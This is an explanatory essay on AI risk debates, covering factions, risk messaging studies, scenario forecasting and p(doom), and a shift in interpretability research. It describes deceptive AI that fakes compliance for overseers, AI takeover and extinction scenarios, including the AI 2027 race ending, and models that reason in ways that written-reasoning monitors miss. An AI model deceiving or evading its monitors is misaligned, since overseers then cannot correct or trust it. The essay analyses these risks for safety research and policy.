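By 2026 the factions had changed. *Doomers and boosters* (eNCA, 2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, describes "warring camps" of doomers and accelerationists, with big technology companies as a cautious middle. It leaves out the Ethics camp, which had been one of the two sides three years earlier. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for NPR, McQue (2026) rejects the idea of two opposing sides. The people pictured at the top of the guide range from Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher and critic of the big technology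 companies, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

Bannon belongs to a faction that the older schemes did not include. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun described "AI populists", who see AI as another way for corporate elites to gain power at everyone else's expense. They mostly protest and vote against data centres, but a few people have turned to violence, including someone who threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The faction crosses party lines. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes conservatives who want to keep chatbots away from children and restrict data centres. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* mentions that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren were on the same side of an AI bill.

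An unusual alliance formed around *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The statement accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signers include Nate Soares, the heads of several groups that want to pause AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc. Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the ideology that Torres sees behind much AI safety work, also signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

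Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the statement, told Constantin (2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*) that the signers "disagree on almost everything". They may well have signed for different reasons. An accelerationist can object to the lobbying for regulation, and a safety researcher to the weakened pledges, without either accepting the other's complaint. So the statement is good evidence that opinion doesn't divide into two fixed camps, but weaker evidence that the signers could agree on a policy.

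The statement's own conclusion is also all-or-nothing. "Not a safe AI company" is a yes-or-no verdict, with no indication of whether Anthropic is more or less dangerous than its rivals, which are also racing, according to the introduction. A regulator would need to know that, though a slogan probably has to leave it out.

### Does worrying about extinction crowd out other worries?

Much of the hostility between Ethics and Alignment depends on the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a June 2023 *Nature* editorial urging people to stop "talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

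*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 participants. The experiments recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short summaries about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

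The existential headlines made people take existential risk more seriously. On a five-point scale of how capable AI is of causing such a disaster, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a whole point. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, but that result was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had planned to test 69 hypotheses, and about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

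The existential headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 on the five-point scale. The best evidence for distraction comes from the second study, where readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and in the larger third study the rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11. Based on the third study's published figures, the true effect was probably between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely.

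In every group, people also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. A few alarming headlines didn't change that order.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi measured what the public believed just after reading some headlines, but critics in the Ethics camp also worry about regulators, universities and funders, who have limited time and money. Voters can worry about both kinds of risk, but a parliamentary committee that spends its only free afternoon on extinction can't spend it on biased hiring software. Testing that version of the claim would require looking at budgets, agendas and hiring. Still, critics should probably stop arguing that warnings of extinction make the public care less about present harms.

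### Do stark messages persuade people?

Supporters of stark messages say that such messages are clear and convey urgency. A commenter on the 2023 LessWrong post thought that most people can easily follow Yudkowsky's basic argument, that building something smarter than yourself seems dangerous. The commenter thought the public would have a much harder time making sense of the AI companies' position, that AI is very risky and that they should build it quickly.

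Stark messages can also reach a lot of people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million. ControlAI's collaborations have had titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". But ControlAI was paying creators who already had large audiences, so the view counts are weak evidence that the wording drew viewers, and they don't measure whether viewers changed their minds.

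In the most direct comparison of messages about AI risk, existential risk was the least compelling of six themes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each theme, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth.

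Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and don't engage much with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. Their data on web searches fit the third. Few people searched for "AI extinction" even after famous scientists and executives warned about it in 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

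The method only ranks messages against each other, so one theme will come last even if all six persuade people, and a message can come first without persuading anybody. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and a badly written message could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way. Trippenbach and colleagues also aren't neutral, since they want to mobilise the public and were looking for the best way to do it.

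Another problem with their advice is that the government might respond to a successful campaign about jobs by funding retraining, which would do nothing to prevent a takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to demand for broader rules, but their experiment didn't test this.

The results are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. A headline about extinction can make people believe in the danger slightly more, even if another message is more likely to get them to sign a petition. Polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite show the same gap. Around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but few put AI high on a list of important problems.

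To test the effect of starkness, researchers would have to keep the danger the same and change only how starkly the message describes it. One group could read that superintelligence will kill everyone, and another that it has a one in five chance of doing so. Some weeks later, the researchers would measure what each group believed and did. Hoes and Gilardi instead changed the danger itself. Trippenbach and colleagues varied both style and theme and found that theme mattered more, which suggests that campaigners may be arguing too much about tone.

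Studies from 2026 measure opinion before and after people encounter a message, which is better than asking which message they prefer, but their designs can't isolate the effect of starkness either. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a "Doomsday" condition in which people read articles about severe, large-scale risks, but these articles differ from the other reading material in subject as well as tone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers a single audience at a book talk, who heard a whole set of arguments rather than one message.

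### The radical-flank effect

A stark message might also help moderates who would never use it themselves. According to the theory of the radical-flank effect, a movement's extreme wing can make its moderates look reasonable. If one group demands that governments ban superintelligence, for example, a legislator may find it easier to support another group that only wants companies to report accidents.

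An extreme wing can also have the opposite effect and discredit everyone associated with it. None of the message tests on AI measured what people thought of a moderate proposal after hearing a radical one, which would be easy to do, so they don't show which effect is more likely.

Moderates can benefit from radicals only if the audience can tell them apart, which is less likely when people see only two camps. AFP's guide puts Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, in the same group as Yudkowsky, who thinks companies like Anthropic are likely to get everyone killed. It also reports that accelerationists call their opponents a well-financed doomsday "cult". Someone who accepts that description will probably think less of the whole group after hearing its most extreme member. So the sorting that Bristow and colleagues warn about could make a radical flank hurt moderates instead of helping them.

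### What stark messages do to the people who repeat them

Even when a message persuades the public, years of repeating it can lead the people who spread it to believe an oversimplified version. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (Buck Shlegeris, 2025) argues that working for radical change carries this risk. Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, uses "radicals" for people who campaign for costly restrictions on AI, such as the staff of MIRI and PauseAI, and "moderates" for people who look for cheap safety measures that companies could adopt now.

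Shlegeris thinks the main difference between moderates and radicals is their audience. Moderates have to convince AI company staff, who know the subject well, will notice a flimsy argument or a bluff, and often teach the moderates something too. Radicals mostly talk to politicians and the public, who know much less and whose attention is hard to get. Radicals therefore benefit from sounding confident and leaving out caveats, and they may have to keep quiet about their political allies' mistakes. Shlegeris describes many radicals as "big fish in a small pond" who have little need to keep up with the details.

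Shlegeris grants that moderates can become too friendly to AI companies and says none of this shows that their strategy is right. Shlegeris wrote the post in under an hour and later regretted not spending longer on it. It relies on personal impressions and describes the advantages of Shlegeris's own job.

Yudkowsky gave the harshest reply. He said that moderates are people selected by their social circle for holding agreeable beliefs, and that the "psychological comfort" of moderation doesn't make a belief true. He cited as examples a 2020 report that put the median date for AGI around 2050 and another, by Joe Carlsmith, that estimated the risk from AI at 5%. He thought both looked absurd in retrospect. He added that people who love being extremists also go wrong.

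Other commenters corrected some of his details, and one distinguished moderate beliefs from moderate strategies. A person may think catastrophe very likely and still decide that persuading a company to adopt better monitoring is the most useful thing they can do. Shlegeris defended moderate strategies, while Yudkowsky mostly attacked moderate beliefs. But moderate strategies can lead to moderate beliefs, because someone who spends every week with AI company staff has a social reason to find the staff's views sensible.

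The argument about the 2020 report also shows how a dispute can obscure the details of a forecast. On one commenter's reading, the report gave about a 25% chance of AGI by 2040, and Yudkowsky's remarks from 2021 implied about 50%. These forecasts do differ, but by much less than the insults suggest.

Several commenters thought the informed audience had drawbacks as well as benefits. One said that moderates get their feedback from reality as AI companies interpret it, so they may come to share the companies' assumptions and blind spots. Another compared the argument to looking for your keys under a streetlight because you can see better there. It is easier to be accurate about which monitor a company should install than about how to prevent extinction, so moderates may reason well partly because they have chosen easier questions. Another commenter objected to the word "radical", since few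 people would call it radical to stop AI if everyone agreed it was about to kill them.

Yudkowsky's complaint and Shlegeris's can both be right. People tend to adapt to what their audience or colleagues reward, which can make campaigners too certain and insiders too agreeable. The thread contains anecdotes on each side but no data. A better test would be to have both groups make dated predictions about AI and compare their scores after a few years.

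People can keep some of the benefits of moderation while campaigning for something drastic. One commenter imagined a PauseAI donor who tries to describe Anthropic's strategy in terms its defenders would accept, and who cares whether they consider the donor well informed. Such a person could carry a placard with a very simple slogan while holding a much more complicated view.

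## How forecasters can keep more than two scenarios in view

People whose slogans are simpler than their beliefs can lose track of those beliefs unless they write them down. One way to do this is to divide the future into several scenarios, each describing a clearly distinct course of events, and give each a probability.

### Seven steps

1. Fix the date and the question. "How will AI turn out?" is too vague, and "What will humanity's situation be on 1 January 2100?" is much better. Forecasters should also state whether they are assuming that someone builds superintelligence, since this could change every number.
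2. List what drives the outcome. For AI, the list might include how fast it improves, how well developers can align it, how many companies or governments have the strongest systems, and whether people can still correct mistakes.
3. Build end states that don't overlap. An end state describes where the world is on the chosen date, whatever route it took.
4. Add "none of these" for anything the list has missed.
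5. Give each end state a probability, and make the probabilities sum to 100%.
6. Write down what evidence would raise or lower each probability.
7. Merge two end states only if no decision depends on the difference between them. This comes last because it is easier to add two probabilities than to split one later.

*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a fuller method, which the research institute RAND developed with the forecasting site Metaculus. The team breaks scenarios into drivers, looks for observable signals, and turns those signals into narrow questions with definite answers. For example, someone worried about a permanent dictatorship might ask whether any government will control more than half of the world's AI chips by the end of 2030. The team prioritizes the most informative questions and uses the forecasts to update the scenarios. When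 an answer surprises them, they re-examine the assumptions behind the scenario.

Keeping this up for years may be the hardest part. RAND has already closed the forecasting programme that did this work.

### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers. The forecaster considers the world on 1 January 2100 and doesn't assume that anyone will have built superintelligence by then.

To keep the end states from overlapping, the forecaster asks these questions in order. Are any humans alive? If so, do any of them still control humanity's future? If so, does a small group hold that control, with no realistic way for anyone else to remove that group? If not, how does life compare with life today? The order settles some awkward cases, such as rule by a dictator who is only a figurehead for an AI. This counts as human survival without control, because the forecaster asks whether humans have control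 before asking whether a small group holds it.

| End state on 1 January 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% |
| Human survival without control: people may live comfortably, but AI makes the important decisions and they can't take that power back | 8% |
| Permanent rule by a few people | 9% |
| A mixed world: large gains and large harms, with no agreement on whether life is better | 38% |
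| Good with serious losses: most people are clearly better off, but after a disaster that killed millions, for example | 25% |
| Excellent: nearly everyone is much better off, without losses on that scale | 12% |
| None of these | 3% |

This forecaster's p(doom) is 5% if "doom" means only extinction, 13% if it also includes human survival without control, and 22% if permanent rule by a few people is added. Three people who agreed on every line of the table could give a journalist these three numbers and seem to disagree by a factor of more than four. None of the three numbers shows that the two good end states add up to only 37%.

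The definition of doom can change even within one paper. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner write that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction this century, but their formula for it also counts permanent disempowerment.

Two forecasters who update identically on the same news can report opposite changes in p(doom) if they define doom differently. Suppose one government gains control of nearly all advanced AI chips, and a forecaster thinks this is three times as likely in a world heading for permanent rule by a few people as in any other. To update, the forecaster triples the 9% assigned to that scenario and rescales the whole list to 100%. Permanent rule by a few people rises to about 23%, and every other scenario's probability falls slightly. Under the broadest definition of doom, p(doom) rises from 22% to 34%, while under the narrowest it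 falls from 5% to about 4%.

Whether to merge end states depends on the decision the forecast is meant to inform. Someone funding research on deceptive AI might reasonably combine the two good outcomes. But someone drafting rules on who may command a superintelligence should separate the outcome where humans survive without control from the one where a few people rule permanently, because strict human command might prevent the first and cause the second.

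### One number, several forecasts

Very different forecasts can also have nearly the same p(doom). Growiec and Prettner show this with a tree of four yes-or-no questions. Does transformative AI arrive, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people? If so, does it take over the important decisions? If it does, are its goals misaligned? If they start out aligned, will it fail to correct them when flaws appear later? If the probabilities of "yes" are p₁ to p₄, then

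p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The first term is for an AI that is misaligned from the start, and the second is for one that goes wrong later. Growiec and Prettner illustrate the formula with several sets of values. Three of these sets give a similar p(doom), but the other outcomes differ a lot:

| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | Doom | No transformative AI | Transformative AI, no takeover | Aligned AI in charge |
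|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 19% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 70% | 11% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 15% | 0% | 20% | 65% |

Someone with the first forecast should prepare for a world without transformative AI, while someone with the third expects an AI to run everything and probably run it well. People who compare only their p(doom)s would miss this disagreement.

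The scenarios in a tree like this can't overlap, and their probabilities automatically sum to 100%. But the tree can still leave out possible outcomes. Growiec and Prettner treat a world without an AI takeover as free of existential risk from AI, so their tree leaves out a dictator who uses obedient AI to rule permanently. They acknowledge that their focus on takeover excludes accidents and deliberate misuse.

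### What people overlook when a branch is missing

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment, first published in 1978, about cars that won't start. They gave students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible causes of a failure into branches, and asked how often the cause fell in each branch. The full tree had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". Some students saw a shorter tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches.

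Students who saw the full tree assigned 39% of failures to those three branches and 7.8% to "all other problems". Those who saw the shorter tree should therefore have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14%. Most of that 39% went to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

Experience didn't help much. Slovic and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had worked on cars for about 15 years on average. Those who saw the shorter tree assigned 21.5% to "all other problems", while the answers of those who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. There were only 29 mechanics, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The experiment only compared the two groups' answers, so it doesn't show which group was more accurate.

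A second study with the shorter trees is more worrying for risk forecasters, because people who saw a shorter tree also thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start. Similarly, someone who thinks only about AI takeover might underestimate both the danger from dictators and the total danger.

Adding a "none of these" category isn't enough, because people give it too little probability. Even the 3% in the example may be too low. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, the value falls outside them 20% to 50% of the time. The broad "mixed world" scenario covers many surprises, which makes 3% more reasonable, but a forecaster should still try to name a few things that might belong in "none of these" before giving it a number.

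### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains these results by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support in a person's mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. Listing the parts of A usually increases its support, because the list reminds people of possibilities or makes them more noticeable.

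For example, suppose someone gives "catastrophe" 2 units of support and "no catastrophe" 8, which makes the probability of catastrophe 20%. Breaking catastrophe into extinction, loss of control and dictatorship might raise its support to 4 and its probability to 33%, even though nothing about the world has changed. If the person then breaks up "no catastrophe" too, and its support rises to 12, the probability of catastrophe falls to 25%.

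Doctors also judge a set of possibilities more likely when more of its members are listed separately. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 22-year-old patient with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors in California. Half gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% from doctors with the short list and 16% from those with the long one. This happened even though all the doctors knew their answers had to add up to 100%.

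The effect can also change what people do. In another of the group's experiments, medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. Of those whose description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% wanted a brain scan, compared with 32% of those whose description also listed four other diagnoses.

These experiments are a good reason to write out the branches, but they also show how a list can mislead. *Fault trees*, the original 1978 paper, reports that people judged a branch more important when it was split in two. The worked example has three terrible end states, two good ones and a single mixed world, which may raise the probability forecasters give the terrible ones. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. A forecaster following this advice would split the mixed world too, perhaps into a rich world with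 mass unemployment and one with frequent AI-enabled wars, and see whether the other probabilities changed.

Listing parts doesn't always raise a probability. Later experiments found exceptions when the listed parts were themselves unlikely.

### Tetlock's scenario experiment

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenarios on political experts during a forecasting study that ran for almost 20 years. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were usually the better forecasters.

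In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada, then split the question into many detailed scenarios involving elections, a referendum in Quebec, the economy and how bitter the dispute became. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the experts' probabilities added up to 100% for the simple question, but to an average total of 158% for the detailed scenarios and 209% among the foxes.

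Someone who considers twenty detailed scenarios one at a time and gives each 8% ends up with a total of 160%, even though no single answer looks unreasonable. *Mind Wide Open*, the economist Bryan Caplan's account of the experiment, reports that foxes who specialised in the subject made the biggest errors, presumably because they found it easiest to imagine how each story could come true. The exercise also led people to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen, so it made them less accurate as well as inconsistent.

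Scaling the foxes' estimates down to add up to 100% didn't restore their accuracy; Collins reports that the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs after scaling. Scaling can't correct a set of estimates if detail has inflated some more than others. Suppose a forecaster gives A 30% and B 70%, then imagines A in such detail that its parts add up to 60%. Scaling the new total of 130% down to 100% leaves A at 46%, about one and a half times the original estimate.

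This is the best evidence against the procedure, because people drawn to the idea of considering several futures are probably closer to foxes than to hedgehogs. It counts more against long lists of stories than against a short list of end states. Still, adding scenarios doesn't necessarily make a forecast better.

### Corrections that can help

Forecasters can estimate the probability of each broad group of outcomes first, then divide it among the outcomes in that group. In the example, they would give the three terrible outcomes a combined probability of 22%, then split it into 5%, 8% and 9%. If dictatorship then seemed more likely because they could picture it vividly, they could raise its probability only by lowering that of the other terrible outcomes.

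Another of Redelmeier and colleagues' experiments suggests that the first, broad question is the easier one. Each of 52 expert doctors judged the chance of just one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient, and the average answers for the four outcomes added up to 164%. But when medical students judged the same patient's chances of surviving the hospital stay and of dying during it, the two averages added up to 99%.

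The two-way answers may also have been wrong, because two-option questions pull people towards 50%, the same partition dependence that affects surveys. A forecaster can therefore make one estimate by dividing broad groups into detailed outcomes and another by adding up the detailed outcomes, then look for the reason if the two differ much.

Asking the same question in different forms also helps. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people estimated how deadly various illnesses are. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 heart attack victims die, and their typical answer was about 13,000. Another group estimated how many victims survive for each one who dies, and their answers implied about 131 deaths per 100,000. The true figure was 16,250. A forecaster who gives extinction a 5% chance could ask whether survival seems 19 times as likely, and reconsider both numbers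 if it doesn't.

Forecasters can also check whether a scenario seems likely to them just because it is vivid. Slovic and colleagues found that people judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, though stroke killed around 11 times as many people. Newspapers reported homicide far more often. Similarly, a robot uprising makes a better film than a world with good medicine and bad politics, but that is no reason to think it more likely.

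Extra detail makes a story easier to believe, but it can only lower the story's probability. If a story has 20 turning points, and each has a 90% chance of going as described given everything before it, the whole story has about a 12% chance of coming true. To avoid being swayed by detail, a forecaster can assign a probability to the outcome before reading any story about it, and afterwards raise that probability only for a reason that would persuade someone who hadn't read the story.

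### How published sets divide the future

In 2023, Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak used a few simple questions to set out five scenarios for AI. If AI progress stalls, the result is "AI-Fizzle". If it continues and civilisation remains recognisable, the good outcome is "Futurama" and the bad one is "AI-Dystopia". If civilisation changes beyond recognition, the good outcome is "Singularia" and the bad one is "Paperclipalypse", in which AI destroys humanity.

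These worlds cover more than ruin and triumph, but each pair still divides the future into good and bad. The 38% mixed world in the example would have to go into "Futurama" or "AI-Dystopia", and people could disagree about which. Aaronson and Barak didn't give the worlds probabilities. They chose extreme cases and warned that we might get a mixture or move from one world to another.

In *Stages of Survival*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes five outcomes by who is in charge and whether there is a catastrophe. In the first, nobody ever has AGI. In two others, people stay in charge of their AIs and either avoid disaster or cause one themselves. In the remaining two, the AIs are in charge, and the result is either tolerable or disastrous. Unlike Aaronson and Barak's set, Mowshowitz's separates the cause of a disaster from the disaster itself.

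But people can agree on what will happen and still classify it differently, as they do with a comfortable world that AI runs permanently. Mowshowitz thinks such disputes explain more of the disagreement over p(doom) than people realise. He also points out that a result has to be able to last. A world where thousands of people own powerful AIs might be safe on the chosen date but about to change, because some owners will let their AIs act freely. Forecasters can account for this by adding a second, later date.

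The October 2026 paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides only the bad outcomes, into human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent disempowerment. Collapse means humanity can no longer preserve or rebuild a civilisation with a viable future, though people may still be alive. The three can overlap, since survivors of an irreversible collapse might also have lost any influence over the future. The paper gives no probabilities, and adding up a separate probability for each outcome would count some futures twice.

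Comparing this set with the worked example shows that the example is missing an end state. Suppose civilisation has collapsed for good, and small groups of survivors live without AI or a dictator. None of the example's first six end states fits, so this future falls under the 3% for "none of these", along with everything nobody thought of. Someone who counted collapse as doom would then have a p(doom) between 22% and 25%. Checking a list against one that somebody else built for another purpose is an easy way to find missing branches.

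Governments mostly build their scenario sets to help officials plan. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios draw on expert opinion and the OECD's own indicators of AI capability, and the OECD considers all four plausible. A forecaster could give them probabilities after fixing the boundaries between them, but they describe only the pace of AI progress and leave the end state open. Rapid progress could lead to any row of the example's table.

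Other sets of scenarios combine drivers. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) crosses how far AI advances with how well workers' skills develop, which gives four possible futures for jobs in 2030. Crossing two drivers is a quick way to get scenarios that don't overlap, but it leaves out anything that depends on a third driver.

The UK's Government Office for Science produced *AI Scenarios 2030* with the AI Security Institute and others, as a shared starting point for government departments. The report states that its scenarios aren't predictions and that the real future may contain elements of all of them. The think tank CFG chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* partly because they were thought-provoking. Both sets are suitable for testing a policy, but it would be a mistake to divide 100% of the probability among scenarios that can come true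 together, or among a few picked partly to provoke thought.

### "AI 2027" and its two endings

A detailed story with two endings can easily lead readers back to thinking in terms of only two outcomes. "AI 2027", which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells such a story almost month by month. A fictional American company automates its AI research and then finds evidence that its best model is misaligned. In the "race" ending, the company carries on for fear of losing to China, and its AIs eventually kill humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it switches to models that people can understand better and manages to align their successors. Most people become rich, but a small committee controls the superintelligence.

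Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* to predict events as accurately as they could, and said it wasn't a recommendation. They described its slowdown ending as a guess at how humanity might muddle through with some luck, and thought it relied on optimistic assumptions about alignment. They didn't endorse many of the actions in either ending, and they invited other people to write competing scenarios.

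The two endings are detailed paths out of a huge number, and both assume that the first part of the story comes true. Many readers nevertheless took them as the two choices open to humanity, and took the title as a date for the end of the world. The story form makes both mistakes easy, because a story needs a date for every event, and two endings that split at one committee's decision look like a complete list.

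In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive. When they published the story, 2027 had been their most likely single year, but their median dates were later. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, and still think there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo also wrote that month that progress had been somewhat slower than in the story, and that his own estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

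The race ending belongs under extinction in the example's table. The slowdown ending is harder to place because it could count as an excellent outcome or as permanent rule by a few people, depending on whether anyone else could still remove the committee.

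## How the framing changes strategy, and how to choose a plan for several scenarios

A forecaster can give careful probabilities to seven end states and still put all their effort into one measure. In AI safety, many researchers treated technical work as the only hope, and some expected a full understanding of neural networks to settle whether an AI was safe. People still argue about AI policy as if governments had to choose between a pause and a race.

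### Technical work as the only hope

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them, among other things, what mistakes the field had made. Three thought it had underestimated public support and government policy. For a long time, most people in AI safety had considered policy a dead end. They thought the only hope was to solve the technical problems themselves, and that whoever built the first AGI would then use the solutions.

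The last step of this plan was always partly political, because a company can ignore a solution that slows it down. Researchers tried to influence AI companies from the inside, and many took jobs there. But Daniel Filan, one of the 17, pointed out that environmentalists mostly pressured oil companies from the outside, while AI safety people seldom did this to AI companies. He found it hard to tell which approach works better.

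The field also neglected possible allies. Eight of the experts called it too insular, and two of them said it had dismissed AI ethics too quickly, although people in both fields want many of the same policies.

The experts had different explanations for the neglect of policy. Jamie Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of governments and too little faith that people could solve coordination problems. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, suspected that researchers wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. If she is right, arguments about probabilities wouldn't have helped much, because researchers had chosen their work before they came up with reasons for it.

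The early focus on technical work is easier to defend than these explanations suggest. The first AI safety researchers were few, mostly good at mathematics, and probably not good at lobbying. They also had little to show politicians. Bernardi thought that ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had made AI mainstream and caused the rush of interest among policymakers. So neglecting policy may have been reasonable in 2012 but a mistake ten years later.

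The other 14 of the 17 experts didn't necessarily disagree with these three, since McLean didn't discuss every subject with everyone. Several experts criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. Three experts also named the opposite mistake, campaigning for a pause that they thought would be unhelpful. McLean asks readers to take the results lightly, and they are better evidence that some insiders regretted the neglect than of how many did.

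By the time of the interviews, many more people were working on governance, and four of the experts wanted still more. Some of this work was technical. One expert wanted research on how an international watchdog could detect that somebody was training a large model, and on off-switches for data centres, which are hard to design because engineers build data centres to keep running through power cuts. A field that divided its options into "technical" and "political" could easily have missed both projects.

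### Complete understanding as the decisive tool

Some technical researchers had their own favourite solution, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network is doing by studying its internal parts. The argument for relying on it is that a deceptive AI can tell its overseers whatever they want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal workings. On this view, looking inside an AI is the only way to be sure of it.

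Evan Hubinger, another of McLean's experts, thought interpretability would let researchers recognise deception fairly reliably. Amodei has made a broader case for it. Users can trick a model into giving dangerous answers in a huge number of ways, and developers discover each trick only when somebody tries it. If developers could look inside the model, they might be able to block all the tricks systematically.

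Hope for a complete solution can make partial ones look unimpressive. Ajeya Cotra told McLean that tests of a model's outward behaviour could provide "up to 85% of what we need". She said people believed "in their hearts" that interpretability could reach 100% after some breakthroughs, but she doubted there was time. She and Ryan Greenblatt wanted the field to put more work into behavioural tests relative to interpretability.

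Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to accept the argument for relying on interpretability, but argued against it in 2025. He thinks the argument is based on a standard for behavioral tests that interpretability can't meet either. Researchers' tools miss some of what happens in a network, and there are no known correct answers to check their explanations against. Proving that something is absent is also very hard. If researchers find no sign of deception in the 90% of a network they understand, there could still be some in the other 10%.

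Nanda therefore treats interpretability as one layer among several. For example, a "probe" uses few resources to test for a known pattern in a model's internal activity. A developer can run probes on everything a model does and send only the suspicious cases to a slower check that uses more resources. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes are a boring technique that works, and that "we need a portfolio of different things". In Wiblin's summary of the interview, the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

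His team changed its work to match. In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for making AGI go well. They now want to test their methods on tasks with measurable results. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic, where researchers were studying whether a Claude model knew they were testing it. Pushing the model's internal activity in one direction worked better than more complex methods.

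Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to aim mainly at fully understanding neural networks, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Some of its tools translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

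The reasons for Anthropic's change partly support the old argument. Lindsey worries that reading a model's answers and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models improve, because they do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning without writing it down than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. So the team has stopped treating complete understanding as its main goal at a time when it thinks looking inside models is becoming more urgent.

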